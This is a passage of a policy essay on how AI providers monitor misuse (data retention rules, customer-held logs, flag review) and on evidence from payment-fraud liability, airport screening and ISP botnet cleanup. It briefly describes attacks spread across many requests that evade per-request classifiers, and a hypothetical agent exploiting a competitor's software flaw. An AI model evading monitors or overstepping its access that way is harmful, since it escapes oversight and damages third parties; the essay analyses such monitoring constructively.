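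A provider doesn't have to keep the full text of every conversation. It could keep only the classifier's scores, but then nobody could later search for a type of attack the classifier wasn't built to notice. It could also keep only the conversations flagged as suspicious. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes this approach for most of the OpenAI models AWS resells, but AWS keeps all traffic by default for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. Keeping only flagged conversations would probably catch someone who tries hundreds of versions of a forbidden prompt, but it could easily miss Houze's example.

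### Anthropic's rule and how customers reacted

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began storing prompts and answers from Claude Fable 5 and the restricted Claude Mythos 5 for 30 days. The rule covered business customers who had zero data retention, on every platform that offered the models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* limited human review to a small group of approved staff, who could read a conversation only if it was flagged for potential serious harm or the customer asked in writing. Customers could keep zero data retention on older models.

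The data-sharing rule undid a promise that had persuaded many companies to approve Amazon Bedrock. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) explains that providers had never seen customers' data on Bedrock before. AWS warned that the data would leave its security boundary, although Anthropic stated on its help page that the data would stay with AWS. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, complained that AWS had heavily publicized the data-sharing option but barely mentioned the setting that lets a company block it. A German user on Reddit called the rule a deal breaker.

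Microsoft told its employees to limit their use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied Anthropic's data retention policy, according to a Reuters report of 10 June cited in PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*. The Free Press Journal notes that Microsoft was selling the same model to customers at the time. Microsoft left the decision to each customer's administrators and warned them that Anthropic would control the stored data. Microsoft also reserves the right to store prompts on models it hosts itself, unless it has approved an exemption, which makes it hard for the company to object to storage in principle.

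The number of customers Anthropic lost because of the rule is hard to measure. On 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic asked AWS to cut off access to both models because of a US export control directive, so for a time even customers who accepted the rule couldn't use them on Bedrock. AWS later restored Fable 5. *As OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) quotes an adviser who said many companies had an "almost allergic reaction" to the rule and that the industry "totally rejected it". The adviser was anonymous and gave no numbers, but works closely with Anthropic and so had little reason to exaggerate.

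In a risk report published in mid-August, Anthropic said the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, "especially if competitors do not follow", but that it was essential for catching attacks spread over many requests.

### OpenAI's offer and Anthropic's response

OpenAI instead promised on 19 August, less than a week after that report, to keep zero data retention for its most advanced models. It also previewed Private Safety Processing, in which software looks for patterns across conversations without letting OpenAI's employees read them. The next day, Reuters reported that Anthropic planned to let business customers keep the required records in their own cloud accounts.

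Anthropic announced this system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and the new Fable 5.1 with zero data retention. OpenAI began rolling out its own system on 22 September, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a blog post by the consultancy Convective. Anthropic's system reached public beta in late November. Bonifacic (2026) reported the change on 23 November in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*.

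The 30-day rule was still the default at the start of December. Anthropic's *Covered Models* applies it to six models, including Fable 5.2, released in November. Eligible customers can still have zero data retention for their own internal applications, but Anthropic describes this as temporary and may withdraw it. That exemption runs through 31 December 2026 on Bedrock, where AWS now stores and reviews the data itself and doesn't share it with Anthropic.

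Anthropic therefore still requires someone to store the records, but gave up holding them itself for customers who object. Rivalry with OpenAI can't fully explain the change. 中财网's *Anthropic修改AI数据保留政策 企业获自主控制权* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, says Anthropic had been preparing it for months with more than 100 customers, including Salesforce. A system like this would also be hard to design in the 13 days between the two announcements.

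The temporary exemption was a bigger concession. When Anthropic announced it, the company also wrote that checking each interaction separately and then discarding the data was "not sufficient", but it agreed to monitor eligible customers that way for the next few months. Its real-time classifiers stayed on for these customers. Only the analysis across sessions stopped, but that analysis was the whole reason for the rule.

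A rival's policy can determine whether a provider keeps monitoring. Suppose a provider earns $1 billion a year from business customers, and stored records save it $40 million a year in lawsuits and lost reputation. If its rivals also require storage and 2% of this business leaves anyway, the provider loses $20 million and keeps the rule. If a rival promises not to store anything and 10% leaves, it loses $100 million and drops the rule. The benefit to outsiders doesn't affect either decision. A law covering every provider would keep the loss near $20 million, which is the best argument this episode offers for requiring monitoring.

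Still, Anthropic adopted a rule it expected to lose business over and kept it for 12 weeks. A provider that cared only about profit would probably have waited for a rival to go first.

### How the two systems divide the work

Both systems leave the records with the customer and let software search them. The table compares Anthropic's system with the version of OpenAI's that preserves zero data retention.

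| | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|
| Where prompts and answers sit | The customer's cloud account | Storage the customer controls |
| Who runs detection | Anthropic, or the cloud company on Bedrock and Google Cloud | OpenAI |
| What the customer receives | A "Safety Case" without prompts or answers | The full alert |
| What the provider's staff learn | Flags go to the customer, and staff can't read conversations | The alert's category and severity |
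| Who investigates | The customer | The customer, while OpenAI decides whether to act against the account |
| Who pays for storage | The customer | Presumably the customer |
| Who pays the reviewers | The customer | The customer |

Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, says in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that zero data retention only moves the burden of investigation to the customer. He was contrasting OpenAI's plan with Anthropic's original rule, under which Anthropic would have kept enough material to investigate a case itself. Anthropic's new system also moves that burden to the customer.

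Storage is probably the smaller part of that burden. AWS's example chatbot, with 1,000 queries an hour, handles at most 3 million characters an hour, or about 2 gigabytes in 30 days, which costs a few cents a month to store. Agents that read whole code repositories produce far more. Reviewing flags would cost the wholesaler $5,200 a year if it got five a week and each took half an hour of a $40-an-hour employee's time. That would use up most of the $6,000 its original check was worth to it.

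OpenAI may still withdraw zero data retention from a specific customer to investigate or prevent severe risks, and its employees may then read flagged conversations. It must first notify the customer in writing, which would also warn a customer with something to hide. Anthropic may withdraw its temporary exemption if a customer misuses it. On Bedrock, AWS can ask a customer about a suspected violation and suspend the customer if it doesn't reply.

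### Customers who review their own flags

Under either system, a customer investigates alerts about its own employees and agents. When credentials are stolen, the customer wants to catch the thief about as much as the other victims do. A thief using the wholesaler's account runs up its bill, may read its files and could make it look responsible for an attack. The wholesaler's staff can also tell more quickly than Anthropic whether a 3 a.m. login came from a colleague. The wholesaler has similar reason to catch an agent that breaks into its own database.

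The wholesaler may have less reason to want an investigation when the misuse benefits it and harms someone else. Suppose its agent has been collecting a competitor's prices through a flaw in the competitor's software, and has done $200,000 of damage. In the earlier example about records, the wholesaler expected to pay 10% of outside harm if nobody could show what its agent did and 60% if someone could. An investigation that produced a clear record would raise its expected payment from $20,000 to $120,000. The wholesaler would also lose the price data. An employee might reasonably conclude that the boss doesn't want to find out what the agent did.

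A flag is also a record, which may give the customer a reason to investigate, because a court that learned of an ignored warning might well treat it as evidence of negligence. But the competitor would first have to find out that the warning existed. OpenAI's system makes that a little easier, because OpenAI also learns the alert's category and severity, and the customer can't delete that information. Anthropic's system sends the flag to the customer. Anthropic's announcement sets no deadline for investigating a flag and no penalty for ignoring one, though its usage policy still applies.

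This problem is probably rare among the customers that now qualify. A large bank has a security team and regulators, and it would lose more from a scandal than it could gain from most misuse. Anthropic says its customers have long monitored employees for insider threats and want help doing the same for agents. A company that a criminal set up to attack others would be a much worse reviewer of its own flags, so keeping the problem rare depends heavily on how carefully providers decide who is eligible.

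Some eligible customers also build products on Claude, and Anthropic lets certain products extend zero data retention to their own business customers. A firm that reviews the flags about those customers has to decide whether to investigate people who pay it. It is then in much the same position as Anthropic in June, though it can probably afford to lose less money before giving in.

Review by the provider isn't a reliable standard for comparison, because a provider that wants to catch misuse can still miss it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier related to chemical and biological weapons.

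### The case for refusing storage

Customers had good reasons to object to the original rule. An American hospital generally needs a special contract with any company that handles its patients' records. One Reddit user quoted by InfoQ had such a contract with AWS but not with Anthropic, so they couldn't legally send Anthropic health data. Farris worried that the US CLOUD Act could let American authorities demand European companies' stored data from Anthropic. And a provider that holds 30 days of conversations from thousands of companies is an attractive target for thieves.

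The hospital's patients are third parties, like the shops, so a provider that stores more data to protect one group exposes the other. A customer that refuses storage may be protecting third parties too.

Keeping the records in the customer's own account removes much but not all of this risk. *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (Popular AI, 2026) distinguishes between where a mandatory copy is kept and whether one exists. A thief or a court could still obtain a copy from the hospital's account. But the hospital already holds the patient records that its staff paste into prompts, so the extra copy adds less risk there than it would at Anthropic.

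Customers also have to trust that the provider's software does only what the provider promises. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by the OpenAI engineer Tetali, suggests using encryption and remote attestation, in which one computer proves to another what software it is running. Customers could then verify some of the promise instead of relying on a policy. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. For example, a customer that had verified one version of the detection software would have to verify it again whenever the provider updated it to catch a new attack.

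### Moving to models the customer runs

A customer that dislikes both systems can download a model and run it on its own machines or on cloud servers it controls, with only the monitoring it chooses.

Forlini reports that more companies are considering this under the name "sovereign AI", meaning control over the chips, servers and models they depend on. The evidence is thin, mostly remarks by advisers and technology executives, and doesn't show how many companies have done so. Rob Gregory, who heads information security at the advisory firm Optiv, described the choice as "trading control for responsibility". Running a model also takes expertise, and downloadable models may lag behind in areas such as coding and financial analysis.

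The motives Forlini describes are about controlling data. Companies fear that a provider will learn their trade secrets, pass them on through a future model or build a competing product. In July, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned that companies using AI give up knowledge as well as money. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose products compete with Microsoft's, say they don't train on business customers' data without permission. But a company that believes this may still not want a supplier to see how it operates.

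None of these companies is reported to have left to avoid monitoring, but few would admit to that, so their behaviour should be more informative. A company that cares mainly about its data should be willing to use a system that leaves the data under its control, and should install its own checks if it runs its own model, while a company that wants to avoid monitoring will do neither. Several large companies have praised Anthropic's new system for keeping data under their control, which fits a concern about data, though Anthropic chose which companies to quote.

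If the wholesaler moves to its own model to protect its price lists and never gets round to installing monitoring, the supplier and the shops are as exposed as if it had moved to avoid monitoring. A strict storage rule can therefore reduce total monitoring, even if it works well on the customers who stay.

### What would settle the dispute

Three rates determine how well each arrangement protects outsiders: the share of customers who stay with the provider, the share of harmful operations that the system detects, and the share of detected operations that someone then stops. Suppose 100 customers each have one harmful operation running through their accounts, and any who leave the provider switch to unmonitored models. The rates in the table are invented.

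| Arrangement | Customers who stay | Detected | Stopped once detected | Operations stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider stores and reviews | 80 | 60% | 90% | 43 |
| Customer stores and reviews | 95 | 60% | 70% | 40 |
| Nobody stores, requests checked one at a time | 97 | 20% | 100% | 19 |

With these numbers, customers would have to stop about 76% of the operations flagged to them to match the provider. Either kind of storage stops far more operations than none, so a provider may lose little by giving up custody to keep its customers, but it loses a lot by giving up storage. Different rates could reverse this. If half the customers left because of the first arrangement, it would stop only 27 operations.

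Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's announcement includes detection or response rates. The providers could publish how many alerts they send, but a low number might mean little misuse or poor detection. Planted tests would be more informative. If a customer's management agreed, a tester could spread a simulated attack over several weeks and accounts without telling the customer's reviewers. The tester would record whether the system flagged the attack, how long the customer took to respond and whether anyone shut the accounts down.

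The comparison would have to account for differences between the customers who choose each system, since a bank with a large security team will probably answer its alerts faster than the wholesaler. Anthropic could reduce this problem by randomly choosing which eligible customers move to its new system first and running the same simulated attacks on those still waiting. The tests should also include an attack that appears to make money for the customer, to see whether its reviewers respond as quickly as they do to a stolen password.

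## Does moving the loss move the monitoring? Evidence from payment fraud

In the earlier calculation, the wholesaler keeps its check on once it expects to pay for about 23% of the harm to others. Real firms may instead respond to liability by fighting claims, hiding evidence, raising prices or carrying on as before. If they do, making deployers or providers liable will compensate some victims but prevent little harm, and the case for inspectors becomes stronger. If firms that have to pay do monitor more closely, and harm then falls, lawmakers may not need to tell them how to do it.

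Payment fraud is a good place to look for an answer because courts, card companies and regulators have several times changed who bears the loss when a thief empties an account.

### Cash machines in Britain and the United States

In the early 1990s, a customer who found an unexplained cash withdrawal had far better rights in the United States than in Britain. After a customer, Dorothy Judd, won a case against Citibank, US banks had to refund disputed withdrawals unless they could prove the customer was attempting fraud. British banks insisted their systems could not be at fault. They told customers who complained that they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative had robbed them.

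*Why Cryptosystems Fail* (Anderson, 1993) used interviews with former bank employees and criminals, along with victims' statements, to study how thieves took money. Most had taken advantage of careless management, and few had broken any codes. In Hastings, a bank clerk issued an extra card for a woman's account and made 43 withdrawals of £200 each. The bank didn't believe her when she complained, and it learned the truth only because the clerk had an attack of conscience.

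Turning customers away also left the banks without central records of complaints, so they couldn't properly monitor patterns of fraud. In June 1992, a British minister said that errors affected at most two of the three million withdrawals made each day. Under pressure from a lawsuit, the banks' side raised the estimate to one in 34,000, or about 88 a day. Anderson guessed one in 10,000, or 300 a day.

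A year after that survey, Anderson reported in *Liability and Computer Security* that US banks seemed to spend less on security than British banks, even though they bore more of the losses. British banks had bought hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant computers that hide PINs from a bank's own programmers, while most US banks protected PINs with ordinary software. Anderson concluded that British banks wanted the modules mainly so they could cite them when fighting customers' claims. In high-risk areas such as New York and Los Angeles, US banks put cameras on cash machines, which helped them settle disputes.

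Anderson later added that US banks had suffered much less fraud and had spent their money more effectively. In *Security Economics* (2012), he recalls that the spending gap puzzled him until Hal Varian suggested moral hazard as the cause. On this explanation, the law protected British banks from losses, so they grew careless, and an epidemic of fraud followed.

The comparison is weaker than its fame suggests. Moore, in *How Shifting Liability Explains Rising Cybercrime Costs*, cites the 1993 survey for the claim that British losses per head were higher, but the survey gives no totals for fraud or security spending in either country. The evidence on spending covers only one type of equipment. Anderson was an expert adviser to customers suing British banks, which gave him access to good evidence but also meant taking a side. Liability wasn't the only thing that mattered, either. Anderson considered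 Italy the country worst hit by card forgery, and blamed fake cash machines and real ones that weren't connected to the banks' computers.

In the case histories, banks that expected to win every dispute often failed to investigate, but the histories don't measure how much fraud the American rule prevented.

They also show who suffered from false alarms. A British policeman who complained about £460 of missing money was prosecuted for attempted deception and convicted, even though his bank had never properly investigated the withdrawals. In the United States, the corresponding mistake was to refund a customer who was lying. Such claims cost the average US bank only about $15,000 a year, although British bankers predicted an avalanche of them.

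### Chip cards in American shops

Criminals can copy a card's magnetic stripe far more easily than its chip. In 2011 and 2012, US card networks announced that the cost of counterfeit cards used in shops would move on 1 October 2015. Until then, the bank that issued the card had usually paid. From that date, as the Chicago Fed's *The U.S. Migration to EMV* (2015) explains, the loss would fall on whichever side, issuer or retailer, still relied on the stripe. (EMV is the technical standard for chip cards.)

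Governments often led the switch to chip cards in other countries, but the US card networks brought it about partly through their own rules, according to the Kansas City Fed. This is a point in favour of leaving monitoring to contracts. Issuers and shops belonged to the same card systems, so the networks could move a loss between them without a new law.

Many firms switched to chip cards. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Says Fraud Costs Dropped 54% Since (EMV) October 2015* (2016) reports that by July 2016, 88% of Mastercard's US consumer credit cards had chips, the number of chip cards had roughly doubled since the shift, and two million merchant locations could read them. At retailers that had finished or nearly finished switching, the cost of counterfeit fraud fell by 54% between April 2015 and April 2016. Visa later put the fall at 76% for merchants that accepted chips, according to Commerce Bank's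 *EMV cards are resulting in a 76 percent drop in card-present fraud*.

These figures come from the card networks and cover only the shops that had switched. A thief with a copied card could take it to a shop that hadn't, so part of the improvement may have come from fraud moving to those shops.

Hayashi (2025), in *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States After the Migration*, looked at debit cards across whole networks and found a less impressive result. Some networks authorise and settle a purchase with a single message, usually after the customer enters a PIN. Counterfeit fraud on these networks rose from $3.20 per $10,000 spent in shops in 2015 to $4.40 in 2017, then fell to $1.70 in 2021 (Kansas City Fed, 2025). On networks that use two messages, the rate didn't fall at all. The 2015 liability shift applied to card payments in shops generally, so it can't explain this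 difference by itself. Chip cards also still had magnetic stripes, which criminals could copy and use.

Many people in the industry believe that chips drove fraud online, where a shop can't read the chip, and American Banker's *EMV's proving its mettle in counterfeit reduction* (2019) describes it that way. The evidence for debit cards is mixed. A second Kansas City Fed (2025) briefing found no significant rise in the remote payment fraud rate after 2015, and suggested that thieves had little reason to move online while they could still use magnetic stripes in shops. Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas (2018) found that the losses merchants bore from remote fraud rose in some lines of business but fell overall. They attributed the overall fall to gaps in their data, and noted that total fraud rates on remote payments had risen.

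The liability shift shows that liability can get firms to install a particular device. It is much weaker evidence that they will monitor more closely, because a shop with a working chip reader was no longer liable for counterfeit cards and had no further reason to look for them. The closest equivalent in AI is a contract like OpenAI's copyright terms, under which a customer loses its protection if it disables a filter. Such a rule works well for chip readers because a payment record shows whether the shop read the chip, but human review is much harder to prove.

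A chip reader also causes few false alarms, because it tests whether a card is genuine rather than whether a purchase looks suspicious. An online shop has to rely on signs such as an unusual delivery address, which honest customers can have too. If fraud did move online, false alarms probably rose with it, but fraud rates don't count the honest orders that shops turn away.

### Refunds for British scam victims

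Neither rule helps people who are tricked into sending the money themselves, and in the United States they usually bear the loss. Among crimes reported to the FBI in 2023, Moore finds losses of $628 million in categories where banks or other intermediaries are usually liable, compared with $11.5 billion where they usually aren't. Moore concludes that intermediaries control fraud well when they have to pay for it.

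But the categories differ in other ways. Investment scams, which make up the largest part of the $11.5 billion, persuade people to hand over their savings, while a thief with a stolen card can spend only up to its limit. People whose banks have refunded them have less reason to report a loss to the FBI. Reported investment losses also tripled between 2021 and 2023, even though Moore classes the victims as bearing the loss throughout that period.

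Britain is a better test because it changed the rule. Since 7 October 2024, banks and other payment firms have had to refund most people tricked into sending money to a scammer's UK account, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. The sending firm can deduct up to £100 and can refuse customers who were too careless, unless they were vulnerable. The rule generally doesn't cover payments abroad, to cryptocurrency exchanges or between a person's own accounts.

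The receiving firm's half is the part most relevant to AI. That firm's customer is the scammer, or someone whose account the scammer uses, and the firm usually has no contract with the victim. Before the rule, it generally paid nothing. It was in much the same position as the wholesaler, whose agent can harm shops that have never dealt with the wholesaler.

Many large banks had already joined a voluntary code in 2019. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the UK's Payment Systems Regulator commissioned, reports that members refunded 68% of their customers' losses in 2023. Firms outside the code refunded 17%, and tended to have the highest fraud rates. A voluntary arrangement had therefore missed many of the firms where it was most needed. ("APP" stands for authorised push payment, the industry's name for a payment that the victim makes.)

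Frontier Economics compared April to December 2023 with the first year of the new rule, using data from firms that handle 95% of these payments. After allowing for seasonal changes, it found that monthly losses were about 21% lower under the rule, or £73 million a year. The table gives its main figures.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Scam losses per £1 million sent | £181 | £116 |
| Scam payments per month | 39,600 | 34,700 |
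| Share of all scam losses refunded | 54% | 65% |
| Yearly losses on payments abroad (2023 and 2025) | £21 million | £60 million |
| Yearly losses on payments to crypto exchanges (2023 and 2025) | £59 million | £153 million |

The refund rate looks low because it includes losses the rule doesn't cover. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) leaves out claims that firms judged ineligible and puts the rate at 88%, or £316 million, for the 18 months to March 2026. Customers made about 438,300 claims in that time, and nearly a third fell outside the rule.

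### Did the refund rule cause the fall?

The firms' own reports suggest that liability led to more monitoring. All firms had a new reason to watch incoming payments, and many bought or built systems to spot accounts that scammers were using. Firms outside the old code more often described big changes. After its chief executive led a review of fraud controls, one firm added software to score payments, a way to hold risky ones, and closer checks on incoming money. Its losses were about 50% below its forecast.

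Fraud also fell most where firms had most to lose. The five firms with the highest rates of incoming fraud cut them by between 52% and 94%, while the five with the lowest cut theirs by at most 23%. A fall of more than half at all five of the highest-rate firms is probably too large to be chance alone, though chance could explain some of it, since firms with unusually bad figures one year often have more ordinary ones the next.

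Other changes happened at about the same time. In 2023 and 2024, more firms began offering a service that checks whether the name on an account matches the one the payer typed. At the end of October 2024, a new law gave firms longer to hold suspicious payments. The regulator had also begun publishing each large bank's record on scams, though firms told Frontier Economics that this had little effect on what they did. According to Plenitude Consulting's *Final APP Scam Performance Data Released by PSR* (2026), losses fell by 18% in the first half of 2024, before the refund rule began. Fraud may have been falling anyway, or firms may have been preparing for the rule, which they had known about since December 2023.

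The rule applied to every firm at once, so there are no unaffected firms to compare against. Frontier Economics says it can't measure the rule's separate effect, but concludes that the rule was a key cause. The Payment Systems Regulator goes further in its summary of the same evaluation and attributes the fall to its policy.

Whether the rule was worth having depends on how much of the fall in fraud it caused. Frontier Economics estimates that the rule makes firms spend an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention, handling claims and paperwork. If fraud would otherwise have stayed level, the rule must have caused at least 60% to 77% of the £73 million fall to cover that cost. If fraud would otherwise have risen, as Frontier Economics thinks likely, a smaller share would be enough.

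Some scammers also seem to have moved to payments that the rule doesn't cover. Losses on payments abroad rose by £39 million a year. Frontier Economics estimates a net result between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million after counting that whole rise against the rule and adding £18 million for scams that victims hadn't yet reported. The rise in crypto scams began before the rule and is mostly already included in the overall figures.

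The rule also leaves out companies that could stop scams earlier. About 69% of these scams start on online platforms such as social media and marketplaces, and they account for 30% of the money lost. Platforms don't have to contribute to refunds, so the rule gives them no new reason to check who is advertising.

### Honest payments that banks held or blocked

Banks stopped more honest payments too, though nobody has published a reliable count. One firm told Frontier Economics that it had "frozen more payments than we've ever frozen before". Others froze accounts they suspected of receiving stolen money, and a consumer group described how this harmed a customer who could hardly leave home and relied on online banking. One payment firm pointed out that delays can also disrupt a business customer's payroll. One bank locked a customer out of online banking after a £13 payment.

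The friction doesn't seem to have put many people off. The number of payments grew by 12% in the rule's first year, and some firms said they stopped fewer honest payments as their systems improved. But before the rule began, the regulator forecast that friction and delays would cost customers £6 million to £25 million a year, and Frontier Economics gives no figure for this cost. Its main estimate, which leaves out payments abroad and scams not yet reported, is a net gain of £17 million to £29 million. Subtracting the regulator's forecast would give a range from a loss of £8 million to a gain of £23 million.

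A bank now has to pay for a scam it misses, but when it stops an honest payment, the customer usually bears the delay. Liability can therefore make a firm too cautious, and the main limit on this is its fear of losing customers. A provider liable for everything its customers' agents did would have the same reason to block too much. Making the wholesaler liable carries less of this risk because it suffers from its own false alarms.

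One worry was that refunds would make customers careless or tempt them to lie. Frontier Economics found no evidence that customers had become less careful. Firms rejected only 0.5% of claims by value as dishonest, though some suspected more fraud than they could prove. Only 24% of consumers knew about the rule in January 2025, so behaviour may change as more hear of it.

### Why AI harm may be harder to price

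British payment firms together see about 35,000 scam payments a month, so a large bank can soon tell whether a new warning works. The wholesaler has a 2% chance of a serious incident each year, so it would wait an average of 50 years for its first. An insurer covering 1,000 such firms would expect 20 incidents a year without checks and five with them, enough to learn from. But cyber insurers became strict only after ransomware had cost them a lot of money.

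Payment losses are also fairly easy to measure, because each is a sum that left an account. Even so, the trade body UK Finance reported more scam claims in 2025 while Frontier Economics reported fewer scams. The results differ because UK Finance counts a claim when a firm closes it and Frontier Economics counts a scam when it happens. Victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them, so the evaluation can't yet show whether investment scams have fallen. A leak of confidential records through an AI agent could take just as long to discover, and its cost would be harder to measure because no bank statement would show it.

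A payment also identifies the account that received it, so the British rule can make the recipient's bank pay. But sending firms recovered only 16% of the money in reimbursable claims, because scammers quickly move it on. The shops waiting for their deliveries may not know which firm's agent emptied the supplier's order book, and the supplier may not know either if it kept poor records.

Finally, banks can afford these losses. The £85,000 limit covers more than 99% of eligible claims in full. For most firms with data, yearly refund costs fell or rose by less than 0.5% of revenue, though one smaller group saw larger increases, up to 2.6%. The wholesaler, by contrast, could pay for only a small part of the harm to the supplier and the shops.

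The payment evidence therefore applies best to AI agents that buy things or move money, because their mistakes are likely to be fairly frequent, modest and visible in somebody's accounts. It is a poor guide to the harm that Anthropic's weapons classifiers are meant to prevent. A provider could run those classifiers for years without a loss that showed whether they worked, and the first loss could be more than the provider could pay.

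## What happens where the payer gains little from monitoring? Evidence from airports, internet providers, cloud logs and DNA orders

The wholesaler saves very little when its check protects other people, whereas a British bank that stops a scam avoids having to refund the victim. The wholesaler is more like an airline whose baggage checks also protect people on the ground, or an internet provider whose customer's infected computer attacks somebody else's website.

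Views on how to secure monitoring differ sharply when the payer gains little from it. Those who would leave it to providers and their customers have to show that firms monitor well even when most of the benefit goes to strangers. The case for a legal requirement depends on evidence that a rule or public money makes monitoring better as well as more expensive. Liability played little part in the four cases below, so they test the argument for relying on it only indirectly, by showing how firms behave without it.

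### Airport screening when airlines paid for it

From 1973, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, made airlines screen passengers and their carry-on bags. Most airlines hired security companies to do it. By 2000, almost 100 of these companies employed about 18,000 screeners, who checked more than two million people a day.

An airline had some reason to want good screening, since a bomb could destroy its own plane. But a person who got past one checkpoint could move freely around the secure area, and many passengers changed planes. *Aviation Security* (2000), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, notes that every year some passengers carried a loaded gun through one airport's checkpoint and screeners found it only at the next airport. An airline that paid for better screeners therefore also protected its rivals, as in Kunreuther and Heal's model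 of transferred bags.

Airlines spent very little on screening. At many of the largest airports, some companies started screeners at $6 an hour or less, when the minimum wage was $5.15. At one airport, screeners started at $6.25 and fast-food workers at $7. Turnover at 19 large airports averaged 126% a year and reached 416% in St. Louis. One airport trained 993 screeners in about a year and employed only 142 of them at the end.

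FAA agents tested the screeners by posing as passengers and hiding guns and other standard test objects in their bags or on their bodies. In 1978, screeners missed 13% of the objects in bags, a rate the FAA and the airlines called "significant and alarming". In 1987, they missed about 20%. The FAA stopped publishing results in 1997 but admitted they were still unsatisfactory.

Paying all 18,000 screeners an extra $2 an hour would have cost about $72 million a year if they worked full time, or 10 cents for each person they checked. The work was also monotonous and the training short, but low pay was the problem the airlines could most easily have fixed.

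GAO also visited five other countries. The pay figures below are in US dollars per hour.

| Country | Who was responsible for screening | Pay | Yearly turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Airlines | Often $6 or less to start | 126% at 19 large airports |
| Canada | Airlines | $5.34 to start | About 50% or less |
| France | Airports | $5.80 to start, at one company | About 50% or less |
| Netherlands | Government | $7.50 minimum | About 50% or less |
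| United Kingdom | Airports | About $8 | About 50% or less |
| Belgium | Airports | $14 to $15 | Under 4% at the main airport |

Canadian airlines also ran airport screening and paid about as little as American ones, yet far fewer screeners left, which makes it harder to blame the airlines for American turnover. One possible reason is that Canadian screeners had higher starting pay than airport fast-food workers, while many American screeners had lower starting pay than those workers. Canadian screeners also had public health insurance and a government certificate.

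In 1998, the FAA and one of the five countries tested screeners in both places with the same objects and procedures. The other country, which GAO doesn't name, had screeners who found more than twice as many of the objects as US screeners did. Most of the five countries trained their screeners for longer, and three routinely searched passengers by hand when the metal detector went off, but GAO warns that it couldn't tell which differences mattered. The test is good evidence that US screening could have been much better, but weak evidence that the airlines' role made it bad.

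### How the FAA mismeasured its own progress

The FAA set itself a yearly target for the share of test objects that screeners found in bags. It combined the results of two kinds of test, one with standard objects that were easy to detect and one with simulated bombs. Between 1998 and 1999, screeners got worse at finding both, but the combined rate went up because agents ran more of the easy tests.

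The actual rates are secret, but suppose screeners find 90% of guns and 30% of bombs, and agents run equal numbers of each test. The combined rate is 60%. The next year, screeners find 88% of guns and 28% of bombs, but four out of five tests use guns. The combined rate rises to 76%, even though screeners found a smaller share of both weapons. A regulator that tested AI monitors could make the same mistake by adding easy jailbreaks to its planted tests.

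The FAA could fine an airline up to $11,000 when a screener missed a standard test object, but it treated the simulated bombs as training and fined nobody for missing them. Airlines therefore had the least reason to prepare screeners for the objects most like those used in a real attack.

Counting actual attacks would have been no better as a measure of screening. In the year to December 1999, none of the world's 13 hijackings took place in the United States or on a US airline, so American screening would have looked excellent.

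### What federal screening changed

After the attacks of September 2001, Congress gave airport screening to a new federal agency, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA). Within about a year, its employees had replaced the airlines' contractors at nearly every airport. Passengers paid a security fee of $2.50 per flight, up to $5 for a one-way trip, and taxpayers covered much of the rest. Better screeners might not have prevented the attacks, because the rules at the time allowed passengers to carry small knives.

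The new arrangement improved pay and training, and turnover fell sharply. It's much less clear whether screeners found more weapons. In 2004, the inspector general of the TSA's parent department told Congress that federal screeners and the private screeners still working at five airports performed about equally poorly. The government paid for both groups, so changing the employer alone seems to have made little difference. In 2015, leaked results showed that undercover testers got banned items past TSA screeners in 67 of 70 attempts.

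That 96% failure rate isn't comparable with the 20% in 1987, because the later testers were probably trying much harder to avoid detection. But it shows that a monitor with public funding and fairly stable staff can still miss most of what a skilled attacker brings.

The reform also changed who could punish failure. The FAA could fine an airline, but now the TSA sets the screening rules and does most of the screening itself. The inspector general can embarrass the agency but can't replace it with a competitor. In the Gujarat experiment, by contrast, separate people checked the auditors' work.

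A fee also doesn't guarantee that the money goes to monitoring. When Congress raised the passenger fee to $5.60 each way from 2014, it used part of the revenue to reduce the federal deficit. Money from a levy on AI providers could be diverted too, unless the law reserved it for inspections.

### Infected computers that their owners barely notice

Malware can make a home computer or camera part of a botnet, a network of machines that a criminal controls remotely to send spam or flood websites with traffic, often without the owner knowing. The internet provider can trace the machine to a customer, but, as *ISPs and Ad Networks Against Botnet Ad Fraud* points out, botnets don't directly affect a provider's revenue. Cleaning up infected machines costs the provider money, mostly for staff who help confused customers.

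In *The Role of Internet Service Providers in Botnet Mitigation* (2010), van Eeten, Bauer and colleagues used an internet domain set up only to catch spam to locate infected machines. Between 2005 and 2008, the domain received connections from about 138 million internet addresses. Of the world's at least 4,000 internet providers, 10 accounted for about 30% of these addresses and 50 for more than half. Most of the 50 were large, established companies that a government could easily find and regulate.

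Providers of similar size commonly differed a hundredfold in their number of infected machines, and even within one country the gap could be more than tenfold. These gaps tended to last. Of the 50 providers with the most infections per subscriber, 28 were on the list in all four years. Providers that earned more per customer did no better than those that earned less.

This suggests that some providers did far more than others under similar costs and laws, which is encouraging for people who favour voluntary monitoring. But providers usually did little. One provider with over four million customers contacted about 1,000 of them a month. If only 1% of its customers had an infected machine, which is a low estimate, it contacted about one in 40 of those customers each month.

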